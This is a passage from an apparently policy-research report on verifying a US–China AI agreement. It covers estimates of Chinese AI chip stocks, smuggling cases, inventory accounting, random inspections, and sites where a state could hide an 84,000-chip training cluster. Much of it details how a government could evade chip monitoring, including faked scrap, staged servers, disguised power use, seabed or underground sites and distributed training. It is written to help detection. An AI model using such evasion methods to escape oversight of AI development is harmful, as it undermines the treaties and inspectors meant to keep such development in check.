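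Estimates of Huawei's output have also been badly wrong before. In July 2025, *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cited reports that Huawei was aiming for 400,000 chips that year. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* doubled the highest public estimate for 2025, to 800,000, to argue that Huawei would trail far behind Nvidia even on "very aggressive assumptions". Epoch AI's central estimate is now also 800,000.

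### The official figure of 1,882 exaflops

In 2026, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology put the country's AI computing power at 1,882 exaflops (an exaflop is 10¹⁸ operations a second). The Star's *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* compared this figure with China's entries in the Top500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, and reported that some experts saw signs of a "dark pool" of computing power.

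The article acknowledges that the two figures measure different things. The Top500 tests machines on calculations with long, precise numbers, which scientific simulations require. AI can use shorter, less precise numbers, which the same hardware can process much faster. Adjusted to the Top500's standard, the ministry's figure falls to between 120 and 230 exaflops, which reduces the factor of 6,000 to roughly 400 to 700.

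Most of the remaining gap exists because owners submit their machines to the Top500 voluntarily, China has stopped entering its best ones, and commercial AI data centres seldom appear on the list. A machine's absence from the list is therefore not evidence that someone has hidden it.

AI chips make a better comparison. If the ministry counted operations on 16-bit numbers, which are usual in training, 1,882 exaflops would equal about 1.9 million H100s at the speed Blablová and Rahman give for the chip. Zakaria's estimate for chips inside China is 1.8 million, so there would be no dark pool to explain. If the ministry counted 8-bit operations, which an H100 performs twice as fast, its figure would equal only about 950,000 H100s.

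This uncertainty makes the official total a poor check on the other estimates. The total would also be of little use for finding a secret cluster, since the government could leave the cluster out or include it without saying where it was.

### What better records could settle

Under an agreement, inspectors could count the chips in China's baseline declaration quite accurately. To work out how many chips China had not declared, they would still need an independent estimate of its total to subtract that count from.

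For legal imports, Nvidia and AMD could supply a count from their sales records, which might almost eliminate the error. For rented chips, ChinaTalk recommends rules that would make cloud companies identify their customers and report them to the American government. Those rules would clarify the largest item in Zakaria's count and keep chips in Malaysia from being mistaken for chips in China.

Customs data can reveal large flows that sellers don't report. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents, twice the number diverted in the example. But customs officers record the value of servers, not the number of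 AI chips inside them, and two countries' figures can differ for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third country.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs and production data to estimate that about 10% of the AI computing power added worldwide since 2022 is in China. One percentage point of a world total of 20 million H100-equivalents is 200,000, so rounding alone could conceal the example's cluster. Large databases also contain mistakes. In April 2026, Epoch AI corrected a bookkeeping error that had inflated its world total by around a million H100-equivalents, twelve times the size of that cluster.

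Smuggled chips would remain the biggest difficulty. Selling them is legal inside China, so their owners might not object to declaring them. But if Beijing declared 600,000 and the true number was 684,000, foreign sales records would not expose the difference, because they would list only buyers outside China.

Chinese production would also be hard to reconstruct. Factory records could show how many silicon wafers were used, but a verifier would also need the yield, the fraction of chips that work. Blablová and Rahman reported yields below 50% at SMIC, the company that makes most of Huawei's processors. If the verifier could only estimate the yield at 50%, plus or minus five percentage points, the number of working chips would be uncertain by 10%. For Huawei's 2026 output, that is 88,000 H100-equivalents in either direction.

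Zakaria's total also doesn't account for chips that fail. If 5% of the 1.8 million chips in China failed in a year, that would be 90,000 chips. Inspectors could ask to see chips that broke after inspections began, but they would have to take China's word for any scrapped earlier.

Chips made after the agreement began would be easier for the verifier to count, because inspectors could record them as they left the factory. The number of older chips would stay uncertain until they wore out or became too slow to matter.

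## How chips could go missing and which records would show it

Under an agreement, inspectors could keep an account of China's declared chips, much as a warehouse keeps track of its stock. The account starts with the number on the baseline declaration. Each year the inspectors add the chips that Chinese factories made and those that arrived from abroad, then subtract the ones that owners scrapped or exported. The result should equal what they find when they count:

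opening stock + production + imports − scrap − exports = closing count

Suppose China declares 1.8 million H100-equivalents, and over the next year makes 880,000, imports 40,000, scraps 60,000 and exports 10,000. The first three figures are close to current estimates, and the last two are invented. The count at the end of the year should be 2,650,000. If inspectors find only 2,566,000, then 84,000 are missing.

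However, the account exposes only the removal of chips from a declared site. China could falsify an entry instead. If it left 84,000 chips off the opening stock, or under-reported production or imports or over-reported scrap by that number, the expected and counted totals would both be 84,000 too low, and the account would balance. Inspectors would therefore have to check each entry against a record that China's government doesn't control.

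### Chips set aside before an agreement

The simplest way to hide 84,000 H100-equivalents would be to leave them off the baseline declaration. If they already belonged to the army or a state laboratory, the government could quietly order the omission. Taking them from a commercial cloud company would involve its managers, technicians and accountants. Some of the largest owners, such as Alibaba, list shares abroad, so auditors might ask where a couple of billion dollars' worth of equipment had gone.

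The main way to find missing chips is to check sellers' records. Scher and colleagues propose collecting several years of sales records from chip designers, including Nvidia and Huawei, and from server makers such as Dell and Lenovo, then checking the buyers against the declared clusters. They expect that even classified government programmes bought their chips through channels that can be traced at some point. Foreign inspectors could check samples rather than every record.

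Licensed imports are the easiest to check. In May 2026 the Commerce Department cleared about ten Chinese firms to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia’s H200 finally reaches Chinese buyers, though maybe not mainland China*. One firm's full allowance would nearly fill the cluster in the example. But American officials would know the buyer and the quantity, so they could question the firm if it later declared only 5,000 chips.

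Most chips are harder to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), of the Dutch non-profit Existential Risk Observatory, report in *How to Catch a GPU* that Epoch AI could name the companies that own 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI attributes another 1.12 million to China as a whole. Koopmanschap and Barten think further research could trace many of the rest and leave about a million chips worldwide unaccounted for. They treat that million as a rough upper bound on the size of a hidden cluster. That bound is twelve times the size of the cluster in the example, so it doesn't rule out much.

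### Smuggled chips

A smuggled chip usually has a sales record too, but the record gives a false destination. Nvidia may know that it sold a chip to a company in Malaysia, but only a check in Malaysia would show that the chip is no longer there. China's government could get such chips by having an ordinary company buy them from dealers, without running a smuggling ring itself. But the dealers, shippers and front companies would each know about part of the transaction, and many of them are outside China.

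C4ADS (2026), a non-profit in Washington that investigates illicit networks, traced three smuggling pathways through ordinary records:

- **Universities and research institutes.** Chinese procurement contracts from July 2025 to January 2026 listed at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, usually inside much larger orders.
- **Shipments through third countries.** Trade data for 2023 to 2025 contained 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China.
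- **Hidden ownership.** Corporate records suggested that the ultimate owners of Megaspeed, the Singaporean company at the centre of the dispute over 50,000 missing chips, may have ties to China.

Some buyers made little effort to hide. One was a research institute under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which publishes China's official computing total. According to C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026), the institute awarded a contract for four A100s to a supplier that was not an authorised Nvidia distributor. Costello (2026), writing for the data company WireScreen, analysed more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records and found that the armed forces had often named restricted Nvidia products in notices on their official channels.

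C4ADS says its figures almost certainly understate the flow, because it counted only chips named in the documents. Even so, 56 chips are less than 0.1% of the example's 84,000. The cases are also of limited use to a verifier because the buyers were open about their purchases. Chinese law doesn't forbid trade in these chips, so a university has no strong reason to keep its tender secret, whereas a programme meant to stay hidden would not publish one.

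In November 2026, Bloomberg found restricted chips at a data centre in Shanghai by reading loan documents. Shanghai Shuoyao, a company, had pledged an Nvidia GB300 NVL72 rack as security for a 96 million yuan ($14 million) loan, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had once argued that such equipment was too big to smuggle. The rack holds 72 Blackwell Ultra chips and can weigh more than 1.5 tonnes.

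The loan documents included the rack's serial number. According to Stan's *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* (2026), Bloomberg's reporters looked it up in a public warranty database and learned that the Taiwanese company Gigabyte had built the rack. Gigabyte would not say who first bought it, and how it reached China is unclear. A second company at the site listed 32 servers with H200 chips and a Blackwell server when it borrowed from a leasing firm owned by a Shanghai government agency. The data centre has links to Megaspeed's founder, but Bloomberg had no evidence that Megaspeed itself sent the equipment, according to Raw Story's *Nvidia's most powerful banned chips turn up at Chinese site* (2026).

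A Blackwell Ultra chip has about two and a half times the peak speed of an H100. If the H200 servers hold the usual eight chips each, the rack and those servers come to roughly 440 H100-equivalents, or 0.5% of the example's cluster of 84,000. A cluster that size would involve far more equipment, but it wouldn't have to leave this sort of trail, because these companies needed to borrow money and a government could pay for its chips out of a secret budget. The C4ADS and Shanghai cases are therefore good evidence that outsiders can expose some commercial smuggling, but much weaker evidence that they would catch a state doing it.

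Inspecting the declared buyer abroad would help, but one visit may not be enough. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) relays an account from unnamed sources that chips for the Chinese developer DeepSeek went into data centres in other countries, passed an inspection there, and were then shipped to China in pieces.

In the Supermicro case, American prosecutors allege that smugglers showed inspectors non-working replica servers, with labels and serial-number stickers, in place of machines already sent to China (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*). One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the visit. Supermicro's co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, whom prosecutors accuse of masterminding the $2.5 billion scheme, has pleaded not guilty (Fortune, 2026). Avellar and Grunewald recommend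 that inspectors confirm the identity of everyone present, check the labels for tampering and test that the equipment works.

Evidence of smuggling also tends to come late. In October 2026 the authorities arrested the owner of a Californian server business over servers worth more than $300 million that allegedly reached China through Malaysia and Singapore. *5G CATS* (2026), a proposal to use 5G technology against chip trafficking, notes that investigators in cases like this pieced the route together from shipping and payment records months or years later. Late evidence would still help inspectors correct their accounts because, as Epoch AI points out, one arrest can expose a smuggler's earlier deals. But by then a hidden cluster could already have finished a long training run.

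### Output withheld at Chinese factories

China could also under-report how many chips its factories make. The government would have to instruct only a few companies, chiefly Huawei and its manufacturer SMIC, and it has great influence over both. Many production workers would handle the chips, but most would not need to know which shipments went unreported.

Proposals for controlling AI chips usually rely on a handful of suppliers outside China. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all of the world's most advanced processors, three firms dominate high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that with so few suppliers, it is feasible to track every new chip from the factory to a monitored site, or to halt production if tracking fails.

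That argument works much better for Nvidia's chips than for Huawei's. When Nvidia sells a chip, an American company holds the sales record, knows the serial number and controls the built-in software. For a Huawei chip, Chinese companies do, and Beijing could tell them to alter the records. According to figures Zakaria published in ChinaTalk, Chinese-made chips account for about half of the 1.8 million H100-equivalents inside China, and smuggled chips for another quarter. Foreign companies' records of legal sales to China therefore cover only the remaining quarter, and that share will shrink as Huawei's output grows. Restrictions on foreign equipment can limit how many chips China makes, but a verifier can't use them to trace where the chips went.

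A verifier would need its own people in the factories. MIRI suggests installing cameras, counting components at several stages of production and making sure that defective parts are disposed of properly. The testing stage, where the manufacturer separates working chips from faulty ones, may be the most useful place to watch. Inspectors there would see the yield directly rather than guess it. They would also have to see the rejects destroyed, because a chip that fails at full speed may still work with part of it switched off.

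Only three of the eight proposals for AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed include inspections of chip factories. The researchers expect today's technology to be enough to track new chips, and they think a secret factory for frontier chips is infeasible for now because it would be so large and complex. But they don't address how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, which is the main difficulty with Huawei and SMIC.

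Chips could also go uncounted before inspections start. If inspectors took six months to get into the factories after an agreement began, Huawei alone could ship about 440,000 H100-equivalents in that time. So the baseline declaration would have to include chips made before inspectors arrived, backed by records of the silicon wafers and memory used to make them.

### Working chips reported as scrap

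Some AI chips fail, so some scrap in the account is normal. If 4% of 1.8 million chips failed in a year and owners reported 5%, they could remove 18,000 working chips from the account. At that rate, removing 84,000 would take between four and five years. Reporting 9% would be enough to remove them in one year, but inspectors could compare the reported rate with failure rates in similar data centres elsewhere.

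The government could quietly order the data centres it runs to overstate how many chips fail. At commercial data centres, it would need help from the operators, whose repair records and orders for replacement parts would have to match the false failure rate.

Scher and colleagues suggest that governments buy broken chips at a reduced price and certify their destruction, so that nobody can repair them and use them in secret. Between rivals, a certificate from the owner alone would prove very little, so inspectors would have to see each chip before anyone crushed it. They would compare its serial number with their records and look for signs that somebody had moved the label from a working chip to a broken one.

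### Gaming cards used together

Gaming graphics cards can also run AI models, and they already turn up in the same trade as data-centre chips. The servers in the October indictment included Nvidia's RTX 4090 and 5090 cards, and C4ADS found a Shanghai university tender for ten RTX 4090s and two restricted data-centre chips.

An RTX 4090 has between a sixth and a third of an H100's peak speed, depending on the precision of the arithmetic. It would take 250,000 to 500,000 of them to reach 84,000 H100-equivalents, and they would draw two to four times as much power as the H100s. Each card also has less than a third of an H100's memory and lacks the fast connections that link data-centre chips, so the number needed would probably be higher.

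These cards are hard to control because millions are privately owned. Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that monitoring them could seriously invade people's privacy. They expect whistleblowers or intelligence agencies to notice anyone collecting very large numbers of cards. A state could spread its purchases over many companies without telling the sellers why, but orders for hundreds of thousands of cards would probably affect prices and stock levels. The cards seem a more realistic source for a cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents than for one of 84,000.

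### Registries and location checks

A registry is a list of every declared chip, with its serial number, owner and location. Owners would have to report each sale, move or failure, so an inspector could pick an entry and ask to see the chip. If the same serial number appeared in two places, at least one label would be false.

Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed include a registry, but only two include measures to detect illegal trade in chips. Even the United States has little of the data a registry would need. Avellar and Grunewald explain that American export records show how many chips a customer has received over time, but not how many are on the site today. Only data centres in a trusted-buyer scheme must keep inventory logs and report twice a year.

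Their study rates several ways of checking where exported chips are, all of which they think could be in use within about a year:

| Check | Maturity | Effectiveness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing export documents | Relatively established | Low | Sellers can forge papers or hide who owns a company |
| Visiting the site | Established | High | Visits are costly, and the owner may stage equipment |
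| Inspecting by video | Relatively established | Medium | The owner may stage the scene or use AI to fake the video |
| Asking at short notice for chosen chips to be sent back | Novel | High | The request interrupts the owner's work |
| Timing a chip's replies | Novel | High | Chips in transit or in storage are out of reach |

The last method relies on the speed of signals in optical fibre, about 200 kilometres per millisecond. A trusted server sends a chip a question, and the chip signs its answer with a secret digital key. If the answer arrives within four milliseconds, the signal spent at most two milliseconds travelling each way, so the chip must be within 400 kilometres of the server. The owner can delay the answer but can't speed up the signal.

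This method works well for showing that a chip sold to Malaysia is still in or near Malaysia. Detecting a move from a declared site to a hidden building 50 kilometres away is harder, because the extra distance adds only half a millisecond of delay, and ordinary network delays can vary by more than that. Under an agreement, inspectors could put a trusted server inside each declared site, which would make short moves easier to detect.

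Scher and Thiergart think the main security problem is protecting the chip's secret key, because anyone who extracted it could make another device answer in the chip's place. They estimate that adding a secure processor to existing chips or servers would take one to three years of preparation, and that building stronger security into new chips would take two to five years, including the time for those chips to replace older ones. In the meantime, inspectors could count chips by hand and install cameras, for which the technology already exists.

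For Huawei's chips, outsiders would have to trust a key that a Chinese company had created or attach their own device. If a chip stopped responding to location checks, they would have a reason to visit. But registries and location checks cover only declared chips, so neither would warn outsiders about undeclared ones.

### Visiting declared halls at random

Inspectors could not recount every chip all the time, so they would visit a sample of halls, the large rooms in a data centre that hold the servers. Suppose that 3% of declared halls have chips missing. The chance that one randomly chosen hall is in order is 0.97, and the chance that 100 of them all are is 0.97 multiplied by itself 100 times, or just under 5%. The chance of finding at least one hall with missing chips is therefore:

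1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

The result is nearly the same whether China has 1,000 halls or 10,000, so sampling a large country takes few extra visits. It assumes that inspectors always notice when chips are missing. If replica servers fooled them half the time, 100 visits would have only a 78% chance of detecting missing chips, and inspectors would need about 200 visits for a 95% chance.

China could try to lower the chance of detection by taking the chips from fewer halls. If only 0.3% of halls were affected, inspectors making 100 random visits would have a 26% chance of finding one, and they would need about 1,000 visits for a 95% chance. But each affected hall would have to lose ten times as many chips, so these halls would probably be among the largest, and inspectors could visit large halls more often.

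Taking a few chips from many halls would not work well either. If 30% of halls each lost a tenth of their chips, inspectors making nine visits would have a 96% chance of reaching at least one affected hall. If they picked 29 serial numbers at random from that hall's inventory and asked to see those chips, they would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing.

Random visits to declared halls would not reveal chips that were never declared, because no chips would be missing from those halls. The visits would make it risky to take chips from declared halls, so a government that planned ahead would use chips that had never been in one.

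### Tracking chips or searching for buildings

Scher and Thiergart, writing for MIRI, would rather track chips than rely on finding secret data centres, mainly because a state could divide a large cluster among small sites. In their example, 20 data centres with 5,000 H100s each do the work of one with 100,000, and a government could afford this even if it costs 30% more. The 84,000 chips in this report's example would fill 17 such sites. Each would use about six megawatts, which Scher and Thiergart think is too little to reveal a site.

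They also point out that an agreement would regulate the chips themselves. At the time, more than 80% of data centres' electricity went to work other than AI, so a search for data centres would lead inspectors to many irrelevant buildings, including some that run classified government networks. Their third reason is that the supply chain is narrow, since fewer than 20 factories are needed to make the world's AI chips.

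The first two reasons apply to China as much as anywhere. The third is weaker there, because some of the factories belong to China, the country under inspection. Tracking also has to begin before a chip disappears, so it can't find chips that were already hidden when the agreement began. Scher and Thiergart accept that inspectors should also monitor data-centre construction, but they expect tracking chips to be more reliable.

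This also helps explain the MIRI researcher's guess that 10,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring, even though the researcher is optimistic that inspectors could find the vast majority of existing chips and effectively all new ones. No calculation supports either end of the range, and the researcher says nobody knows the true number.

The top of the range may be too low. It is meant to cover every country in the agreement, yet Epoch AI's central estimate for smuggled chips in China alone is 660,000. The range can be right only if most of those chips are declared or found. Many might be, because commercial owners could want to keep using them legally, and Scher and colleagues propose offering payment or subsidised electricity to owners who move their chips into monitored facilities. Such offers would not persuade a government that had bought the chips in order to hide them.

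## Where a hidden cluster could be housed

Idle chips are easy to hide in a warehouse. To run 84,000 H100-equivalents, however, a government would need space, a large and steady supply of electricity, cooling, and people to make repairs. All of these can leave traces, and the choice of site determines which traces a verifier could look for.

### Power, heat and repairs

An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and the server around it also has to run ordinary processors, memory and fans. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, puts the working total at about one kilowatt per H100, plus 30% to 110% for cooling. With the most efficient cooling in that range, 100,000 H100s would need 130 megawatts. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, put the figure at about 150 megawatts, including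 the switches that connect the servers. For the example's cluster, these estimates give:

84,000 × 1.3 kW ≈ 110 MW

84,000 × 1.5 kW ≈ 125 MW

About 100,000 American homes use that much electricity on average.

The power a cluster needs depends on the type of chip. On Parshall's figures, servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips need about 0.9 to 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, including cooling, so a cluster built with them could run on 80 to 95 megawatts. Huawei's chips do less computing per watt than Nvidia's. If they needed twice as much power as H100s for the same computing, the cluster would draw 220 to 250 megawatts. Huawei's chips are the ones whose production China could most easily under-report, but this extra power demand would make them the hardest to run discreetly.

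Nearly all of this electricity turns into heat, which has to leave the building. Cooling towers that removed 125 megawatts of heat entirely by evaporating water would use about 4,400 tonnes a day. Scaling up Parshall's estimate for 20,000 chips gives at least 17,000 square metres for the servers, or between two and three football pitches, and another 4,000 square metres for cooling.

The servers also have to stand close together. Teague and colleagues describe a network for 8,192 chips in which 256 switches connect the servers and 36 more connect those switches. Copper cables between racks work over about three metres, and the optical cables in the first layer of the network work over about 50 metres.

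A cluster this size breaks down many times a day. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about eight a day. At the same rate per chip, a training run on 84,000 chips would have about 40 a day. Some interruptions need only a restart. Parshall estimates one hands-on repair a year for every 16 chips, or about 14 a day for a cluster of 84,000. A modest team could manage that in a single building if it had enough spare chips, cables and optical parts.

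The table compares five kinds of site for housing 84,000 H100-equivalents. The ratings are rough judgements, which the rest of the section explains.

| Site | Feasibility | Extra cost | What could give it away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undeclared hall in a known data centre | High, if the site is very large | Low | More power and cooling than the declared chips need |
| Building on a heavy industrial site | High | Low to moderate | Unusual cooling equipment; too little output for the power used |
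| Underground or military site | Moderate to high | High | Excavation, power supply and outlets for heat |
| Seabed | Low | Very high | Shipyard work, cable-laying and repair ships |
| Many smaller sites linked by fibre | High for running models, less certain for training | Low to very high, depending on the size of the sites | The number of buildings and people involved |

### Places that already use a lot of power

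In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide the search for undeclared computing into two tasks: accounting for everything that known AI data centres do, and ruling out hidden data centres and large scattered collections of chips. An undeclared hall inside a known data centre falls under the first task. It would cost little extra because the site already has power, cooling, fibre connections and technicians. Deliveries of servers would also not look strange there.

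The main drawback is that the hall would add to the site's electricity use. Parshall assumes that a host must use at least five times as much power as the hidden cluster, because a cluster that used a larger share would be noticeable. By that rule, the example's 84,000 chips would need a host that draws 550 to 625 megawatts. A government could divide the chips among several smaller data centres, but under an agreement inspectors would visit all of those sites. If inspectors metered the electricity entering a site and the electricity reaching the declared chips, an undeclared hall could use no more than the difference.

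The government could also secretly train a model on declared chips while claiming that they were serving users. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, found that a power meter outside the chips can expose this, at least when the chips train in step with one another. The best evasion method they tried escaped detection in about one run in seven after a day of monitoring, but it needed 93% more computation to get the same result. At that rate, 84,000 chips would do the work of about 43,500. Good metering would therefore give a cheating government a reason to use hidden chips instead.

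Heavy industrial sites have large power connections and don't get regular visits from AI inspectors. The biggest aluminium smelters draw more than a gigawatt, and Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* gives 1.2 gigawatts for one in Saudi Arabia and 1.6 for one in Bahrain. The example's cluster would add about a tenth to the Saudi smelter's power consumption.

Few sites are that large. Parshall counts roughly fifty industrial sites in the United States that average 150 megawatts or more, including refineries, chemical complexes, steel mills, smelters and chip factories. A 150-megawatt site could mask only about 20,000 H100s. China probably has more of these sites, since it makes over half of the world's aluminium, but none of these studies counts them.

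The owner could avoid raising the site's power use by cutting production, but Parshall points out that this only moves the evidence elsewhere. In the United States, the lost output would appear in production statistics and emissions reports, and plants that generate their own electricity must report monthly how much they generate. In China, the government would be both hiding the chips and compiling the statistics, so a foreign verifier would need its own way to measure output.

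Even so, Teague and colleagues think ordinary-looking industrial buildings would be the easiest of the options they consider for hiding a cluster. Equipment can arrive in normal shipments, workers come and go without attracting attention, and construction leaves few signs. The cooling equipment would be harder to explain, because a steelworks has little reason to install enough chillers for a large data centre.

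### Military and underground sites

A military base has guards, staff who are used to secrecy, and a plausible reason to refuse visitors. Putting the cluster underground would also hide the building from satellites, and China's armed forces have decades of experience with tunnels. Teague and colleagues suggest that a state could use a mine or a newly dug cavity, supply power from outside the public grid, and pass the construction off as mining or civil engineering. Technicians could still walk up to a broken server, a big advantage over a cluster on the seabed.

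However, rock doesn't hide everything. Unless the cavity already existed, a hall of 17,000 square metres with a five-metre ceiling would mean removing 85,000 cubic metres of rock, plus more for access tunnels and cooling. The site would also have to release 125 megawatts of heat. Removing it with air that warmed by 15°C would take nearly 7,000 cubic metres of air a second. Water that warmed by 10°C would need a flow of only three cubic metres a second, but the heat would still reach the surface, either in a small river of warm water or through cooling towers.

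Generating power off the grid leaves its own traces. Diesel generators supplying 125 megawatts at 40% efficiency would burn about 750,000 litres of fuel a day, or some 25 tanker loads. A nuclear reactor would avoid these deliveries. Scher and Thiergart note that American naval reactors produce between tens and the low hundreds of megawatts of electricity, and that the United States has at least 100 of them. They conclude that a state could covertly arrange hundreds of megawatts for a set of hidden sites, although it would not be easy. States do seem able to build that much capacity, but a new reactor on land is a large project that the government would also have to conceal or explain.

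### On the seabed

Other researchers had suggested underwater data centres as a way to evade an AI agreement. In September 2026, Teague and colleagues published a study of whether a state could train a frontier model on 100,000 H100-equivalents under the sea, and whether outsiders would notice. They concluded that it is possible in principle but much harder than using a site on land.

An underwater data centre consists of sealed capsules full of servers. A cable from the shore supplies electricity and carries data, and the surrounding water takes away the heat. Microsoft's Project Natick kept 864 servers in a steel capsule off the Orkney Islands from 2018 to 2020. Fewer than 1% of them failed, about an eighth of the rate on land, probably because the capsule was full of dry nitrogen and nobody was inside to knock things loose. Microsoft nevertheless ended the project in 2024.

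Highlander, a Chinese company, is the only one now running such centres commercially. It has two capsules off Hainan, each with about 400 servers, and a partly submerged facility near Shanghai. The Shanghai facility was drawing 2.3 megawatts in May 2026, about 2% of what the example's cluster would need.

An underwater cluster could get enough power and cooling. Submarine power cables already carry around a gigawatt, and seawater cools servers efficiently. One early capsule from Microsoft's Project Natick used only 3% of its electricity for cooling.

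The main obstacle is maintenance. When a part fails in a sealed capsule, it stays broken until a ship lifts the capsule out. Natick's operators could move work to other servers, but a large training run depends on thousands of optical connections that technicians regularly have to clean, unplug and plug back in. Filling the capsule with nitrogen does little to prevent faults in these connections. A state could install many spare chips and connections and accept long delays, but this would be very expensive, and secrecy would be the only benefit.

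The study's detection estimates are more favourable to the state. Teague and colleagues assume that a cluster drawing 150 to 200 megawatts would fill 75 to 100 capsules, spread over 1.7 to 9 hectares of seabed. A satellite could pick out its heat only if the sea surface warmed by more than it naturally varies, which is at least 0.3°C. Currents dilute the heat. If a 200-megawatt cluster were 100 metres wide and its heat mixed through 10 metres of water, the slowest current that would keep the warming to 0.3°C is:

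200,000,000 ÷ (4,000,000 × 0.3 × 100 × 10) ≈ 0.17 metres per second

The 4,000,000 is the number of joules needed to warm a cubic metre of seawater by one degree. Coastal currents are usually much faster than 0.17 metres per second, and 0.10 metres per second would be enough for the example's 125 megawatts. Satellites have tracked warm water from a South Korean nuclear plant for up to 100 kilometres, but that plant is far larger and releases its heat at one point on the surface.

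A cluster would be much harder to hide in shallow, calm water. Teague and colleagues calculate that a 150-megawatt cluster in nearly still water would warm the surface by about 0.7°C, or 2.4°C in summer, when the upper layer doesn't mix with the colder water below. They therefore rule out lakes and sheltered inlets. Their calculation also weakens Webster's suggestion that a lake could help mask the heat of a data centre at the military complex in south-west Beijing.

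Sound is a slightly better clue than heat. The cluster's transformers would hum at 100 hertz, twice the frequency of China's electricity supply. A sensor would have to be within about 5 to 20 kilometres to detect the hum. China's territorial sea extends 22 kilometres from the coast, so foreign sensors would probably have to be inside it. The US Navy's long-range network for detecting submarines would be of little help for capsules at a depth of 35 metres, because it relies on a deep layer of water that carries sound a long way.

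Hearing a hum would not prove much either, because ships, pumping stations and wind farms make the same sound. To confirm what was there, someone could send an underwater drone to scan the seabed with sonar. China might well detect the drone, so Teague and colleagues think an agreement would have to permit such surveys explicitly.

Construction would be the easiest stage to spot. About 60 ships worldwide can lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 can lay the heavy power cables that a large cluster would need. Radar satellites can follow these ships even if the crews switch off the ships' tracking signals. The capsules resemble submarine hulls, which only 14 to 17 countries can build at full size. China is one of them, so it would not need foreign help, but satellites can watch its shipyards.

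A cable might not arouse suspicion if China laid it before an agreement began, or if it looked like part of an ordinary commercial project. But ships would still return to the same spot for repairs throughout the training run.

These are all order-of-magnitude estimates, and the one for the loudness of the hum could be wrong by 15 decibels in either direction. The comparison with land doesn't require precise figures. Teague and colleagues accept that a mine or a factory might be easier to find once it was running, but think the difficulty of hiding marine construction outweighs this.

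### Training across many sites

A government could also divide the chips among many smaller buildings. This would reduce efficiency very little when running a model, because a copy of a large existing model fits on 16 H100s and the copies need to exchange little data. Training is harder to divide because all the chips are adjusting the same model.

In the simplest method of training a model across several sites, each site has a full copy of the model and works on a different portion of the training data. After each batch, each site calculates how every weight in its copy should change. The sites then exchange these numbers, average them and update their copies, so that all the copies stay identical. An exchange may happen every few seconds and involves one number for every weight in the model.

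In October 2025, Epoch AI published a design for a network to connect a much larger cluster than the example's. The cluster would use 10 gigawatts at 23 American sites, along 4,800 kilometres of fibre, to train a model with 72 trillion weights. Each exchange would take less than a quarter of a second, so training would be at most 5% slower than at a single site. The links would need 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable, yet the network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres. On the same assumptions, two pairs of fibres could carry the exchanges for a model with a trillion weights, and a government that can lay its own cables would not find them difficult to install.

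Nobody has built Epoch AI's network, but companies have done similar things on a smaller scale. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings, and Nvidia tested training a model with 340 billion weights across two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. Dylan Patel, a chip analyst quoted in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, says Microsoft has signed fibre deals worth more than $10 billion to connect its data centres. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes that it is still unclear how widely developers can spread the sites for training runs as large as Nvidia's.

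Another family of methods reduces the need for fast links. In DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, each site trains on its own for many steps and then sends the total change in its copy of the model. In *A Link Budget for Learning*, Reddy (2026) simulated how good the connection has to be. Sending five bits per weight instead of the usual 16 was enough, and the link could be down for 2% of the exchanges. At those settings, one wavelength of light in a 1,000-kilometre fibre could carry an update for a trillion weights in about six seconds. But Reddy derived the requirements from a model with only 22,000 weights, and the tests on language models were too short to show what a long training run needs.

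According to Rahman's *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), the largest published training run of this kind produced Covenant-72B, a model with 72.7 billion weights. The chips spent 94.5% of their time computing, so slow links caused little delay. Another survey, *The Rise of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), describes a similar method for models with up to 100 billion weights.

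Training Covenant-72B took 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about a thousandth of what the example's cluster could do in six months. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* estimates that training over the internet is growing about twentyfold a year and could technically work at frontier scale. The groups doing it probably won't gather enough chips this decade, according to the paper, but a government with 84,000 hidden chips would already have enough.

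### What splitting costs

Rahman, who works at MIRI, built a simulator to estimate how much computation a developer loses by using small sites and ordinary internet connections. There are three main losses:

- The copies drift apart between exchanges, which wastes 2% to 10% of the computation.
- Compressing the updates wastes about 1%.
- Averaging many copies that have learned different things is the largest loss in most cases, and can waste anything from 10% to 85%.

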